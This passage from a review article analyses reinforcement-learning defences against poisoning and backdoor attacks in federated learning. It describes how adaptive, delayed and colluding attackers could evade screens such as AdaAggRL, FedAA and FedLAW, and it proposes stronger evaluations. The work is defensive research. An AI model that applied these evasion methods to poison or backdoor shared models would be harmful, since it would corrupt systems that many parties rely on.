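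They also tested three subtler attacks, in which malicious clients know the honest clients' models. ALIE keeps its changes within the normal variation between honest models. Min-Max changes the malicious model as much as possible while keeping it no farther from any honest model than honest models are from each other. In local model poisoning, the attackers also know the aggregation rule. Each cell shows how often a method included the rare client, then how often it included malicious clients.

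| Method | Relabelling | ALIE | Min-Max | Local model poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 0% / 0% | 0% / 22% | 0% / 17% | 0% / 35% |
| FLAME | 0% / 0% | 0% / 19% | 0% / 29% | 0% / 30% |
| Voting, fixed weight | 75% / 0% | 71% / 10% | 57% / 14% | 49% / 17% |
| Voting, agent trained during the rounds | 87% / 0% | 76% / 9% | 65% / 11% | 55% / 17% |
| Voting, agent trained in advance | 99% / 0% | 76% / 9% | 74% / 10% | 64% / 15% |

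With the agent trained in advance, the framework included the rare client in most rounds and let in malicious models at most about half as often as multi-Krum and FLAME did. But FedAvg, which includes every malicious model, was more accurate than multi-Krum and FLAME under these three attacks. The attacks evidently did less damage than losing the rare client's data, so they weren't a severe test of the framework's security.

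Jiang and colleagues write that voting makes the framework more resistant to backdoors, but they didn't test any. They criticise earlier methods because backdoors "may not be reflected in accuracy", yet their own voters compare models only by accuracy. A malicious client whose backdoored model handles ordinary images well could win the vote, and the agent would then earn a higher reward for giving that client more weight.

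## How strong is the evidence that these agents resist poisoning?

In nearly all the experiments so far, the researchers who built an agent also chose the attacks used to test it. Stopping those attacks is a useful result, but a real attacker can read the published method and look for an attack the agent fails to detect. A test is therefore stronger evidence if its attackers know how the defence works and can adapt to it.

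### The tests side by side

The table compares the tests of four agents.

| Agent | Clients | Malicious share | Attacks | Compared with | Repeated runs | Did the attacker adapt to the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedDRL | 5, 10 or 15 | 20% | Untrained or spoiled models, falsified data, alternating attack | FedAvg, FedProx | None reported | No |
| FedAA | 100 (300 on EMNIST) | 10–40% | Same-value, sign-flipping, Gaussian, inner-product manipulation | FedAvg, Ditto, lp-proj, clients training alone | None reported | No |
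| AdaAggRL | 100, with 10 per round | 20%, and up to 95% in one test | Inner-product manipulation, local model poisoning, explicit boosting, learned attack | Five fixed rules, FedDefender, FedVal | None reported, fixed random seeds | In one attack, but the defence adapted last |
| Trust-aware deep Q-network | 10, with 5 per round | 20% | Backdoor | Three other agents | Five | No |

GAAvernor faced larger malicious shares than most of these, up to 90%, and some of its attackers timed their behaviour to mislead the agent.

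None of the four studies compares its agent with any of the other three, so their results can't be used to rank the agents. An outside group could run at least part of that comparison, because the code for FedAA and AdaAggRL is public.

All four studies use CIFAR-10, but their accuracy figures aren't comparable. FedAA's clients train a small network, while AdaAggRL's train a much larger ResNet-18. The studies also divide the images among clients differently, and FedAA's scores probably come from models that clients had retrained on their own data.

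The same share of malicious clients can pose different threats, depending on how many clients there are and how they are sampled. With five clients, 20% is one attacker with nobody to collude with. When 20 of 100 clients are malicious and ten are drawn at random each round, about 10% of rounds have no attackers. In 2.5% of rounds, or about 13 of AdaAggRL's 500, at least half the participants are malicious.

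*Defending Against Sophisticated Poisoning Attacks with RL-based Aggregation in Federated Learning*, the AdaAggRL paper, can be compared with *Learning to Attack Federated Learning* (2022) because it uses the same learned attack and the same numbers of clients and attackers. In the 2022 experiments on handwritten digits, the attack cut Krum's accuracy to about 10%, whether or not the clients' data were alike. In the AdaAggRL experiments, Krum's accuracy was 15.6% when the data differed but 68.8% when they were alike. The clipped median scored 42.5% and 55.5% in the same two settings, close to the original result of about 50%.

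The attack on Krum was much weaker in one of the two settings than in the original experiments. This may be because Wang and colleagues trained with a higher learning rate and for half as many rounds. But resisting this attack is AdaAggRL's most impressive result, so it would help to know whether the attack was at full strength.

Comparisons with older aggregation rules also tend to favour a new defence. For example, inner-product manipulation was designed with rules like Krum in mind, so it is a harder test for Krum than for an agent that uses different signals.

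This attack is a relevant test for FedAA, though, because FedAA also screens clients by distance. The 2025 version of *FedAA* adds it on CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits, with 10% or 20% of clients malicious. On CIFAR-10, FedAA's accuracy was 0.873 without an attack, 0.870 with 10% malicious clients and 0.861 with 20%. That is slightly better than Ditto and lp-proj.

Clients training alone are again a tougher comparison. In the paper's other experiments, their accuracy was 0.852 when either none or 10% of clients were attackers, and 0.871 when 20% were. If the same clients were malicious here, FedAA's lead of about two points became a one-point deficit at 20%. On digits, FedAA stayed a point ahead. The paper's experiments with this attack don't include EMNIST, where FedAA's shared model had clearly been useful.

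### What an adaptive attacker changes

An adaptive attacker knows how the defence works and shapes its contributions accordingly. It looks for the contribution that does the most damage among those the defence will accept:

$$\max_{\Delta}\ \text{damage}(\Delta) \quad \text{subject to the server accepting } \Delta$$

In the norm clipping example from the start, honest clients send updates close to 1.0 and the server clips every update to a length of 2. If one client in five is an attacker that knows this rule, it does the most damage by sending −2, which lowers the average from 1.0 to 0.4. This worst case describes the defence more fairly than its success against a careless attacker would.

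For a learned agent, a neural network sets the boundary between accepted and rejected updates, so evaluators have to search for this worst case because they can't work it out by hand. If the agent keeps learning during the rounds, the attacker can also influence how the boundary moves, because the agent trains on data from the clients' behaviour.

*A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning* (2024) describes a separate attack for each of several fixed robust aggregation rules and reports that the attacks broke all of them. Surviving standard attacks is weak evidence that an agent would withstand an attack designed for it.

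### Attacks learned by reinforcement learning

Attackers can also use their own agent to carry out this search. In a 2021 workshop paper, *Coordinated Attacks Against Federated Learning*, Shen, Li and Zheng proposed an early version in which several malicious clients learn to attack together. Li, Sun and Zheng developed the idea in 2022.

In their version, the malicious clients know the server's aggregation rule and training settings but not the honest clients' data. They behave normally at first and use changes in the global model to estimate what the combined data look like. They then train an attacking agent in a simulation of the federation. The agent's reward is the rise in the global model's loss, the reverse of GAAvernor's defensive reward.

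The attacking agent maximises damage over many rounds, so it can accept a small effect now for a larger one later. Older attacks solve a separate problem each round and ignore later rounds. In one run, five malicious clients happened to be selected together around round 200, and accuracy dropped sharply under every attack. Accuracy recovered quickly under the older attacks but stayed low under the learned one. By the calculation above, at least five attackers should be selected together about 25 times in the experiment's 1,000 rounds.

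The learned attack also needed fewer attackers. It was highly effective with 8 malicious clients out of 100, while inner-product manipulation and local model poisoning had no meaningful effect even with 10. The learned attack did no significant damage with 7, but the boundary between 7 and 8 is probably less sharp than it looks. At least one attacker takes part in 53% of rounds with 7 attackers and 58% with 8, so the difference in damage may come from the particular random draw.

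The 2023 workshop paper *Learning to Backdoor Federated Learning* extended the approach to backdoors. It argues that existing defences looked adequate because most of the backdoor attacks they faced were designed by hand.

### Defences trained against simulated attackers

A server can train against simulated attackers, just as an attacker can train against a simulated server. The order in which they move matters. Suppose the server has a choice of two defences, the attacker has a choice of two attacks, and the table shows the accuracy for each combination.

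| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Defence B | 0.50 | 0.80 |

If the server commits to a defence first, the attacker will respond to A with attack 2 and to B with attack 1, so the server should choose B and expect 0.50. If the attacker commits first, the server can choose the better defence against either attack and get at least 0.80, a gain of at least 30 points with the same defences.

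A server that uses a published method has in effect moved first, as the leader in a Stackelberg game. In the AdaAggRL experiment, the defence adapted last instead, so the result corresponds to the 0.80 in the example, not the 0.50.

*Meta Stackelberg Game* builds on the 2023 method that trains a policy in simulation and keeps adjusting it during real rounds. It treats the server as the game's leader and also covers servers that don't know which attack they will face. It describes each malicious client by its aim, method and settings, such as a backdoor's trigger. The simulation draws the attacker's type at random from a pool.

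Training for the best average result over the pool wouldn't be enough. If attack 1 had a probability of 80% in the example, defence A would average 0.84 and B only 0.56, but a server that chose A would be stuck with 0.40 whenever attack 2 came. The method therefore looks for a policy that becomes good after a small adjustment to the attack at hand. In simplified form, it chooses the policy's parameters $\theta$ to solve

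$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim Q}\big[J_D(\theta_\xi,\ \phi^*_\xi,\ \xi)\big], \qquad \theta_\xi = \theta + \eta\,\nabla_\theta J_D(\theta,\ \phi^*_\xi,\ \xi)$$

Here $\xi$ is an attack type drawn from the pool $Q$, $\phi^*_\xi$ is that attacker's best response, and $J_D$ is the server's expected total reward. The adjusted parameters $\theta_\xi$ are one learning step away from $\theta$.

In each round, this agent observes the global model and chooses settings for an aggregation rule and a repair step, rather than a weight for each client. The server applies the repair step to the finished model to weaken backdoors. The agent's reward is the negative of the repaired model's loss, so it can also learn from backdoors if the simulation includes them.

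To get data for the simulation, the server starts with a small sample of the clients' combined data, an assumption similar to FLTrust's, and uses a generative model to produce more. If the server doesn't know how many attackers to expect or what they will do, it makes a rough worst-case guess and trains against learned attacks. For unknown backdoors, it generates the most damaging triggers it can find and assumes the attacker has chosen the target class that is easiest to plant.

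During the real rounds, the server adjusts the policy for a fixed 50 rounds for handwritten digits and 100 for CIFAR-10. It can't measure the clients' true loss, so it estimates the rewards from generated data and from data inferred from clients' updates. Inferring data from the updates raises the same privacy problem as AdaAggRL.

*Meta Stackelberg Game* reports strong results, including against attacks that weren't in the training pool. It also reports that the policy failed when either the training in simulation or the adjustment in the real federation was left out. This agent is better designed for adaptive attackers than the others, but it still assumes that the actual attack resembles something in the pool.

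### Clients that behave well and then attack together

A server that keeps a record of clients' past behaviour can give attackers a reason to wait before poisoning. In the earlier trust example, a check flags malicious clients in 60% of rounds and honest ones in 20%, so each clean result halves the odds that a client is malicious and each flag triples them. If a client starts with a 20% chance of being malicious and passes 20 checks in a row, the server's estimate falls to about one in four million.

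If this client now begins to attack, the estimate takes 14 rounds to rise back above 50%, even if the check flags the client every time. If the check flags it at the expected rate of 60%, this takes about 40 rounds. A group that waits and attacks together could do a lot of damage in that time.

The server can shorten the delay by giving old evidence less weight, but an attacker can then wait until its past bad behaviour counts for little. AdaAggRL's counter is a compromise in which good behaviour cancels a client's earlier failures but earns no credit against later ones.

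AdaAggRL's comparison of a client's current and previous data might make a sudden attack easier to notice, because the data would differ from the client's earlier honest data. This may help only the first time the client attacks, however, because the server keeps only the last reconstruction and would then compare one attack with another. If many clients start attacking in the same round, they also shift the average that the other two comparisons use.

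He and colleagues say they did not let FedAA learn $M$, the percentage of clients it keeps, because of this kind of delayed attack. If colluding clients sent normal updates for long enough, the agent could learn that keeping everyone was best and raise $M$ to 100%. The group could then attack without any of its updates being excluded. The same argument applies to any cutoff that an agent keeps adjusting during real rounds, including AdaAggRL's threshold if its agent continued to learn after deployment.

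The most direct evidence on delayed attacks is still GAAvernor's 2020 test, in which 70% of the clients behaved honestly for 1,000 rounds before attacking, and accuracy didn't drop. AdaAggRL was tested against the learned attack of Li and colleagues, which begins with 100 honest rounds, so it may have faced a delayed attack too if Wang and colleagues kept that timing. FedDRL trains its agents afresh on each round's models, so a good record shouldn't help an attacker. FedDRL's test with an alternating attack partly checks this.

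### Clients that poison with steady data

AdaAggRL's main premise is that attackers' reconstructed data change from one appearance to the next. Wang and colleagues suggest, as future work, an attack that limits these changes while poisoning the model. Until somebody tests such an attack, AdaAggRL's resistance to an attacker who knows its main signal is unknown.

Wang and colleagues retrained the learned attack against a version of AdaAggRL, but that may not have covered this. In Li and colleagues' design, the attacking agent controls only three numbers: how large the malicious update is, how long the attacker searches for it, and how closely it should follow the direction of honest updates. None of these directly controls how steady the reconstructed data look. If Wang and colleagues kept that design, even much longer training might not have produced an attack that gets around the defence.

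Charts in the AdaAggRL paper show that existing attacks can already get past part of the defence. The learned attack's data were less stable than honest clients' data but quite similar to the global average, because the attackers had estimated that average themselves. Explicit boosting sometimes produced stable data far from the average. If an attack's data were both stable and close to the average, AdaAggRL would have little except reconstruction quality to detect it with.

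Consistency appears to help attackers evade other defences. *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* cites PoisonedFL, an attack that evaded leading defences using malicious updates that stay consistent over many rounds. The paper presents the attack's success as a reason for servers to use memory, but doesn't test its own agent against PoisonedFL. That success doesn't prove that AdaAggRL would fail, because consistent updates don't necessarily produce steady reconstructions.

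Having to look steady might also weaken an attack. If the most damaging steady attack lowers the model's accuracy by only a point or two, AdaAggRL will have protected the model even without identifying the attacker. Experiments should therefore measure the remaining damage as well as the detection rate.

### Does training on one attack help against another?

An agent that learns to exclude models with huge parameters may not have learned to detect small, coordinated changes. To measure this, researchers could train a separate agent on each of several attacks and test every agent on all of them. With four attacks, that gives 16 results. Four show how well the agents handle the attacks they were trained on, and the other 12 show how well their training transfers to different attacks.

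The four studies in the table don't report such a comparison. Chen and colleagues train both of FedDRL's agents within each round, so the agents are freshly trained when they face each attack. FedAA's agent learns during each experiment, under the attack being tested. Wang and colleagues don't say what AdaAggRL's agent had encountered before three of its four tests.

Palit lists sign flipping, colluding updates and another form of model poisoning among the attacks for the trust-aware deep Q-network, with 10% to 50% of clients malicious. The reported results cover only the backdoor attack with 20% of clients malicious. Detection was close to chance even in that setting, so it isn't clear what the agent could have learned that would transfer to the others.

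The failure of the unadjusted policy in *Meta Stackelberg Game* is the closest thing to direct evidence, and it is discouraging. The policy could have failed because of differences between attacks or between simulated and real clients, and it would take another experiment to tell which. Real attackers may also mix methods. *Meta Stackelberg Game* finds that simply combining existing defences works badly against mixed attacks, partly because the defences interfere with each other. FedDRL's mixed scenario, with two kinds of attacker and a weak client, was an easier version of this problem.

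### How many malicious clients are realistic?

Most of these experiments make 20% of the clients malicious, and some use a much larger share. Li and colleagues note that such shares were already customary, with two influential earlier studies of untargeted attacks using defaults of 20% and 40%.

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues challenged the custom in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2022). They argued that an attacker on a large production system would control far less than 1% of its clients, and that simple defences that need little computation work well at such shares. In a federation of 100 million phones, 20% would be 20 million hijacked devices.

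The answer is different for small federations. If five hospitals train a model together, one compromised hospital makes up 20% of the clients. FedDRL's experiments with 5 to 15 clients are realistic in this respect, although a hospital would be easier to identify and hold responsible than an anonymous phone.

A low share of malicious clients is also plausible only if each one is hard to obtain. Where anyone can enrol, an attacker can register fake clients instead of hijacking real ones. Palit cites 2025 research on malicious clients that disconnect and then rejoin with a new strategy. A client that returns under a new identity also leaves its record behind, which would defeat the memory in AdaAggRL and the trust-aware deep Q-network. Checking identities at enrolment might prevent this more effectively than any aggregation rule.

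The learned attack complicates the picture, since it needed only 8% of clients to do serious damage. That is still far above the shares Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for phones. Li and colleagues also derive a bound on how much their attack loses because its simulated data differ from the clients' real data. If $h$ is the honest share, $\delta$ the difference between the data and $H$ the number of attack rounds, the loss is at most proportional to

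$$\frac{h}{1-h}\;\delta\,\sqrt{H}$$

The first factor is 4 when 20% of clients are malicious and 99 when 1% are, so the attackers' guarantee gets much weaker as they become rarer. The bound depends on assumptions that neural networks don't meet, and it doesn't show that rare attackers must fail.

When few clients are malicious, mistakes about honest clients become the larger concern. Suppose one client in a thousand is malicious and the server draws 100 clients per round. About 90% of rounds then contain no attacker. An agent that catches every attacker but also excludes 5% of honest clients would exclude about 50 honest clients for each malicious one. An agent that learns during real rounds would also encounter attacks in only about 48 of every 500 rounds.

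### What would a convincing test look like?

Tests should let attackers design their attack after the defence is finished. Researchers would train the agent, fix its policy, and then give another team the code, the trained network and ample computing power. If the agent keeps learning after deployment, the attackers should also be able to train against that learning process. They wouldn't normally get the server's validation examples, but providing them in one run would show how much the defence depends on keeping them secret.

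The attacking team should be free to choose what it optimises. Against AdaAggRL, its goals should include keeping the reconstructed data steady. Against FedAA, it should use colluding clients whose models lie close together, on a dataset where clients gain a lot from the shared model. Each agent should also be tested against clients that behave honestly for a long time and then attack together, and against attacks that its designers kept out of training.

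The share of malicious clients should match the setting: one client out of five or ten for a group of hospitals, and 0.1% to 1% for phones, with higher shares as a stress test. Some runs should have no attackers. Attackers should try equally hard against the undefended average and the other agents, adapting the attack to each.

The test also needs many more runs. Across Palit's five runs, the deep Q-network's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 4 points. With $n$ independent runs of each method and the same spread $s$, the standard error of the difference between two methods is

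$$s\,\sqrt{2/n}$$

For five runs this is 2.5 points, larger than many of the improvements reported in this literature. It would take 32 runs of each method to reduce it to 1 point, which is enough to detect a 2-point difference with reasonable confidence. Using the same random draws for both methods could reduce the number of runs needed.

The results should include each agent's worst score over all attacks, because an attacker will pick the attack that works best. They should also include the lowest accuracy during training. A model that collapses for 50 rounds and then recovers can have a good final score, even though clients used the damaged version in the meantime. The test should also measure how often the agent excludes honest clients with rare data and how accurate the global model is for them.

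## Do the agents do better than simpler ways of setting weights, and at what cost?

Most experiments compare the agents with fixed rules such as Krum, the median and FLTrust. Since 2025, researchers have also published agent-free methods that learn weights, track clients' records or sort clients by test loss. These methods are a closer comparison because they use much the same information as the agents.

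### Learning the weights by direct optimisation

*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* presents FedLAW, which treats the aggregation weights $a_i$ as unknowns in the same optimisation problem as the global model $w$:

$$\min_{w,\,a}\ \sum_{i=1}^n a_i f_i(w), \qquad \sum_i a_i = 1,\quad 0 \le a_i \le t,\quad \text{at most } s \text{ weights above zero}$$

Here $f_i$ is the loss on client $i$'s own data. Without the two limits, the best solution would put all the weight on the client with the lowest loss. The cap $t$ prevents that, and $s$ forces the server to exclude some clients. With 200 clients, 80 of them malicious, $s$ would be 120.

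The obvious way to solve this is to alternate, first fixing the model and choosing weights, then fixing the weights and improving the model. But the first step then looks only at losses, so it can miss a client that reports an honest loss and sends a reversed gradient. FedLAW instead takes into account how the weights change the next model:

$$\min_a\ \sum_i a_i\, f_i\Big(w - \lambda \sum_j a_j g_j\Big)$$

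A group of clients does well if the step its members jointly propose lowers their own losses. The server can't compute those losses, so it needs a second exchange with the clients. It sends them a trial model built with the current weights, and each client returns its loss $\tilde f_i$ and gradient $\tilde g_i$ at that model. The server then gives each client a score:

$$h_i = a_i + \lambda\beta\; g_i \cdot \sum_j a_j \tilde g_j \;-\; \beta \tilde f_i$$

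A client's score rises if its gradient agrees with the weighted average and falls as its loss increases. The server keeps the $s$ clients with the highest scores and moves their scores to the nearest permitted weights.

Suppose four honest clients send gradients of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 and an attacker sends −1.0. Each starts with a weight of 0.2, so the weighted average is 0.6. Each also reports a loss of 0.5 and sends its same gradient again at the trial model. With $\lambda = \beta = 0.1$, the honest clients score about 0.156 and the attacker 0.144. If $s = 4$, the server drops the attacker.

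But the clients report their own losses. If the attacker claims a loss of 0.3, its score rises to 0.164, the highest of the five, and the server drops an honest client instead. The FedLAW paper proposes filtering out suspiciously low losses. In a test where attackers sent misaligned gradients and understated their losses, their weights still fell to nearly zero, but later than they would have without the false reports.

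The middle term of FedLAW's score closely resembles the formula GAAvernor uses to train its policy. GAAvernor compares each client's gradient with a gradient computed on the server's own data, while FedLAW compares it with the weighted average of the clients' gradients. FedLAW therefore works without server data but requires an honest majority of clients.

#### The guarantee

Let $b$ be the number of malicious clients. The main theorem requires $2b + 2 \le n$ and assumes that no malicious gradient is longer than the longest honest one. The server can approximately enforce this second condition by clipping gradients. With high probability, the expected merged gradient lies within a distance $\eta$ of the honest average $g$. This distance grows with the number of attackers, the differences between honest clients and the noise from small training batches. If $\eta$ is smaller than the length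 of $g$, the expected merged gradient still points roughly in the direction of $g$, at an angle to it whose sine is at most $\eta / \|g\|$.

The bound is loose. It includes a term of $\sqrt{2b\varepsilon/\lambda}$, where $b$ is the number of attackers and $\varepsilon$ measures how much honest clients' losses differ. On CIFAR-10 with 40% of clients malicious, the measured $\varepsilon$ averaged 0.010 and $\lambda$ was 0.01. With 80 attackers, this term alone is 12.6, so the guarantee about direction can hold only if the honest gradient is longer than that. The guarantee must also fail late in training, as the honest gradient shrinks towards zero.

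The proof sets $s = n - b$ and $t = 1/(n-b)$, so every client the server keeps must get an equal weight. It therefore covers FedLAW's choice of clients but not unequal weights among them. The experiments loosened the cap only slightly, to $t = 1/(s-10)$. With 120 clients left, an equal share is 0.0083 and the cap is 0.0091, so no client could get more than about 9% above an equal share. Most of FedLAW's success therefore probably comes from screening clients, although the paper credits some of it to adaptive weighting of the honest ones.

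#### Results with 200 clients

The table shows accuracy on handwritten digits, averaged over five runs, with strongly non-IID data and 40% of clients malicious. Bulyan applies Krum repeatedly to select updates and then trims extreme values. The double attack mixes reversed gradients with randomly altered models.

| Attack | FedAvg | Krum | Median | Centred clipping | Bulyan | FedLAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
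| Label flipping | 56.1% | 75.6% | 72.8% | 54.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Reversed gradients | 10.0% | 61.9% | 52.1% | 10.0% | 83.8% | 87.4% |
| Backdoor | 79.7% | 16.9% | 67.9% | 81.5% | 33.9% | 87.9% |
| Double attack | 68.3% | 62.4% | 76.7% | 10.0% | 85.5% | 87.5% |
| ALIE | 84.2% | 11.6% | 56.0% | 81.6% | 21.2% | 70.1% |

FedLAW wins or ties under the first four attacks. Under ALIE, whose updates stay within the normal variation between honest ones, plain averaging (FedAvg) beats it by 14 points. The pattern is the same on CIFAR-10, where FedLAW reaches 28.3% and FedAvg 33.0%. The paper argues that attackers who stay close to the honest direction can't do much harm. The FedAvg results on the digits support this, but they also mean FedLAW's screening did more harm than the attack.

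These experiments gave FedLAW, Krum and the trimmed mean the true share of attackers, which FedLAW used to set $s$. Without this information, a server could start with $s = n$ and lower $s$ gradually, or choose $s$ by validation.

FedLAW updates its weights only in the first 20 rounds, which adds 20 exchanges to the 200 rounds for digits or the 400 for CIFAR-10. The weights are then fixed, so a client that behaves well for those 20 rounds can attack for the rest of training and keep its weight. The paper suggests continuing or repeating the updates where late attacks are likely, which requires more communication. Without those extra updates, FedLAW could not respond to the kind of delayed attack that GAAvernor withstood.

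### Reputation and clustering without an agent

A reputation system can use hand-written formulas to carry evidence from round to round. *FLARE* (Younesi, Kiss and colleagues, 2025) gives each client three scores. The first compares the direction of the client's update with the average of its own past updates, the second measures how far the update lies from the others in the round, and the third reflects how regularly and promptly the client takes part. Reputation falls faster than it rises. Clients above a threshold are trusted, those below half the threshold are excluded, and those in between have reduced influence.

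FLARE sets the same kinds of numbers as AdaAggRL's agent, but by rules. Late in training, for instance, it multiplies the importance of the consistency score by 1.5, and if it detects scaled-up gradients, it doubles the importance of the distance score. These rules are easy to inspect, but somebody has to foresee each situation that needs one.

They can also contain mistakes that no training would correct. As printed, FLARE's threshold falls as more clients look suspicious, so a large attack makes the server more lenient. If the threshold starts at 0.6 and drops by half the share of clients that look suspicious, a 40% share lowers it to 0.4, and a client with a reputation of 0.25 is no longer excluded. FLARE's consistency score also shares AdaAggRL's weakness against attackers that poison steadily.

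With 100 clients, 5% to 30% of them malicious, Younesi and colleagues report robustness gains of up to 16% over other methods. They also built an attack to evade detection, which blends an honest gradient with a synthetic one and adds a small drift each round.

#### Sorting models by their loss

FedDRL's experiments did not include an accuracy threshold, but Kritharakis and colleagues use a similar method. Their server computes each model's loss on its own clean data and splits the losses into two groups, using the lowest and highest losses as starting points. It then averages the models in the low-loss group with equal weights. This method doesn't require anyone to set a threshold or guess the number of attackers.

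The reinforcement learning method was tested with ten clients, five of which began to attack in round 15 of 50. Under label flipping on handwritten digits, it reached 98.4% accuracy, while multi-Krum reached 49.8% and FedAvg 36.7%. On CIFAR-10, it did no better than multi-Krum, reaching 64.9% under label flipping compared with multi-Krum's 65.1%.

Kritharakis and colleagues sketch why this can work with only one honest client. Suppose the loss measured on the server's data is always within $\delta$ of the true loss, and the server keeps only the model with the lowest measured loss. That model's measured loss is no higher than the honest models' average, so its true loss is at most $2\delta$ above their average true loss. If the honest models' true loss averages 0.50 and $\delta = 0.03$, the selected model's true loss is at most 0.56, whatever the attackers send. The sketch doesn't cover the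 method itself, which averages a group of models instead of keeping one.

All these clients had similar data. The method always makes two groups, so if ten honest clients have losses spread evenly from 0.50 to 0.59, it discards five of them. With similar data, this lowers accuracy only slightly (67.0% on CIFAR-10 without an attack, against 67.3% for FedAvg), but with non-IID data, the discarded clients could be the only ones with examples of a certain class. An agent rewarded for the merged model's accuracy could at least learn from the resulting drop in accuracy.

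#### Clustering when the number of attackers changes

Splitting clients into two groups also works badly when attackers poison only some rounds. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lets the number of groups vary. The server reduces each gradient to a point in two dimensions, using the two directions in which the gradients differ most, and groups points that lie close together. It sets the distance threshold for grouping based on the gap between two clients it knows to be honest, and normally keeps the group that contains them.

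Honest clients with unusual data may lie just outside that group. A small neural network generates artificial points around the group's edge, and the server groups everything again. An artificial point between the group and an isolated honest client links the two. The server then discards the artificial points and averages the remaining real gradients. A limit on the distance from known honest clients is meant to stop attackers from forming a chain into the group.

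EnCAgg needs at least two clients that are certain to be honest, which amounts to trusting their data, although Zhang and colleagues write that it needs no trusted data. Its theoretical guarantee against attacks hidden outside the two chosen directions is also weak, because the bound on how far an accepted malicious gradient can lie from an honest one grows with the number of parameters. For 50 clients and FedAA's CIFAR-10 network of 62,006 parameters, the bound includes a term about 6 million times the variance in the second direction.

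### What fixed rules can prove

Fixed rules can come with a guarantee that holds for every possible attack. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, call a rule robust to $f$ malicious clients, with coefficient $\kappa$, if

$$\|\text{merged update} - \text{honest average}\|^2 \le \kappa \times \text{average squared distance of honest updates from their average}$$

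no matter which $f$ clients are malicious and what they send. The server usually doesn't know $f$, so it prepares for some number $\hat f$. With $n$ clients and $\hat f \ge f$, no such rule can achieve a coefficient below

$$\frac{\hat f}{n - f - \hat f}$$

A rule that averages each update with its nearest neighbours and then applies Krum comes within a factor of 84 of the lowest possible coefficient, which the table gives for 100 clients.

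| Actual attackers | Prepared for 10 | Prepared for 20 | Prepared for 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| 20 | No guarantee | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 40 | No guarantee | No guarantee | 2.00 |

Preparing for too few attackers can lead to very large errors. Suppose three honest clients send 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and two attackers both send −1,000. A trimmed mean that drops one value at each end still includes one attacker's value and returns about −333. The attackers can make the error as large as they like by sending more extreme values.

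Preparing for too many attackers does less harm than preparing for too few, but it still does some. With no attackers, a server prepared for 40 has a coefficient six times as high as one prepared for 10. The coefficient multiplies the spread of honest updates, so this difference hardly matters when clients' data are alike but can matter a lot when they differ. FedAA's results follow the same pattern. It lost less accuracy by keeping far too few clients than by keeping slightly too many.

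#### Why half the clients must be honest

These guarantees hold only when fewer than half the clients are malicious. Suppose five clients send 1.0 and five send −1.0. The server should return 1.0 if the first five are honest and −1.0 if the other five are. It receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so no rule can return the right answer in both. Chen, Zhang and Huang cite a 2021 proof that the problem is intractable once half the clients are malicious.

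Reinforcement learning doesn't overcome this, and neither does a longer record. If half the clients shift their image labels by one class and train on them in every round, their updates are as consistent as the honest ones. The server needs outside information about which labels are right. GAAvernor, FedDRL and FedAA get it from labelled data on the server, as do FLTrust and loss-based clustering, while EnCAgg gets it from clients known to be honest. AdaAggRL's reported resistance to 90% malicious clients can't extend to every attack unless its simulated training supplied such information.

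#### Do any of the agents have a guarantee?

The evidence for FedDRL, AdaAggRL and the trust-aware deep Q-network is experimental, and none of them has a bound comparable to those above. Pan and colleagues analyze what a GAAvernor agent could achieve by putting all its weight on one client that is always honest, but they don't show that training will produce such an agent. *Meta Stackelberg Game* bounds the number of steps its agent needs to get close to an equilibrium in simulation, but that bound is weak evidence of accuracy in a real federation with unfamiliar attacks.

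For FedAA, a bound follows from the fixed screen. Let $h$ clients be honest and $f$ malicious, with $h > f$, let $D$ be the largest distance between two honest models, and let the server keep at most $h$ models. If it keeps an attacker, it must have dropped some honest client with an equal or larger sum of distances. Writing $d$ for the distance between these two models and applying the triangle inequality to both sums gives

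$$d \le \frac{2(h-1)}{h-f}\, D$$

With 80 honest and 20 malicious clients, any attacker's model that passes is within 2.6 $D$ of an honest model, and with 60 and 40, within 5.9 $D$. The agent can't break this bound, because a weighted average can't lie outside the range of the models it combines, but it doesn't tighten it. The bound limits distance but not direction, so it doesn't rule out the earlier example of inner-product manipulation, in which the global model moved exactly the wrong way.

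A server with clean data could test the agent's merged model against a fixed rule's merged model in every round and send out the better one. The chosen model would never do worse than the fixed rule's on the server's data in that round, however badly the agent had been trained.

### Is reinforcement learning needed?

The case for reinforcement learning is weakest in FedDRL. The clients' models stay fixed while its agents train, so the agents are only searching for the maximum of a fixed function.

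The server could choose clients by ordinary search instead. With only a few clients, it could test every subset. It could also start with all the clients and repeatedly drop the one whose removal helps most, which takes at most 55 tests for ten clients and 5,050 for 100. Like an agent, this second method can miss good combinations, for instance when removing either of two attackers alone makes no difference but removing both does.

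For continuous weights, the server could compute a gradient, as GAAvernor does, to get the effect of every client's weight at once, whereas an agent that receives only a reward gets a single number per trial. FedDRL's reward is accuracy, which has no useful gradient, but the server could optimise the loss instead.

An agent can have an advantage over simpler methods when a choice in one round affects later rounds. Any search that considers only the current round will rate highly a client that helps now and does harm later, but an agent whose training includes the later rounds can learn to reject that client. GAAvernor, AdaAggRL and the agent in *Meta Stackelberg Game* are designed for such cases, and the last is also designed for attackers that respond to the defence.

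A trained policy can also combine signals whose meaning changes over time. For example, a large distance between models may be normal early in training but suspicious later. FLARE uses hand-written rules for this case, whereas an agent could learn rules that nobody thought of. AdaAggRL's lead over FLTrust under the learned attack is consistent with this advantage.

But a server can keep a record without reinforcement learning. FLARE does this, and Bayes' rule can update a belief about each client without any rewards. Someone could also train an ordinary classifier on simulated attacks, where the malicious clients are known, to estimate how suspicious each client is. Reinforcement learning adds something only if the server's own decisions have delayed effects that such a classifier would miss.

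Two tests would show whether the agents do better than simpler methods. Researchers could retrain an agent with a discount factor of zero, so that it considers only the current round, and replace it with a classifier that receives the same signals and history. If accuracy stayed the same in both tests, the benefit would come from the signals. On present evidence, reinforcement learning looks unnecessary for choosing weights within one round. It could plausibly help with defence over many rounds, but this is unproven.

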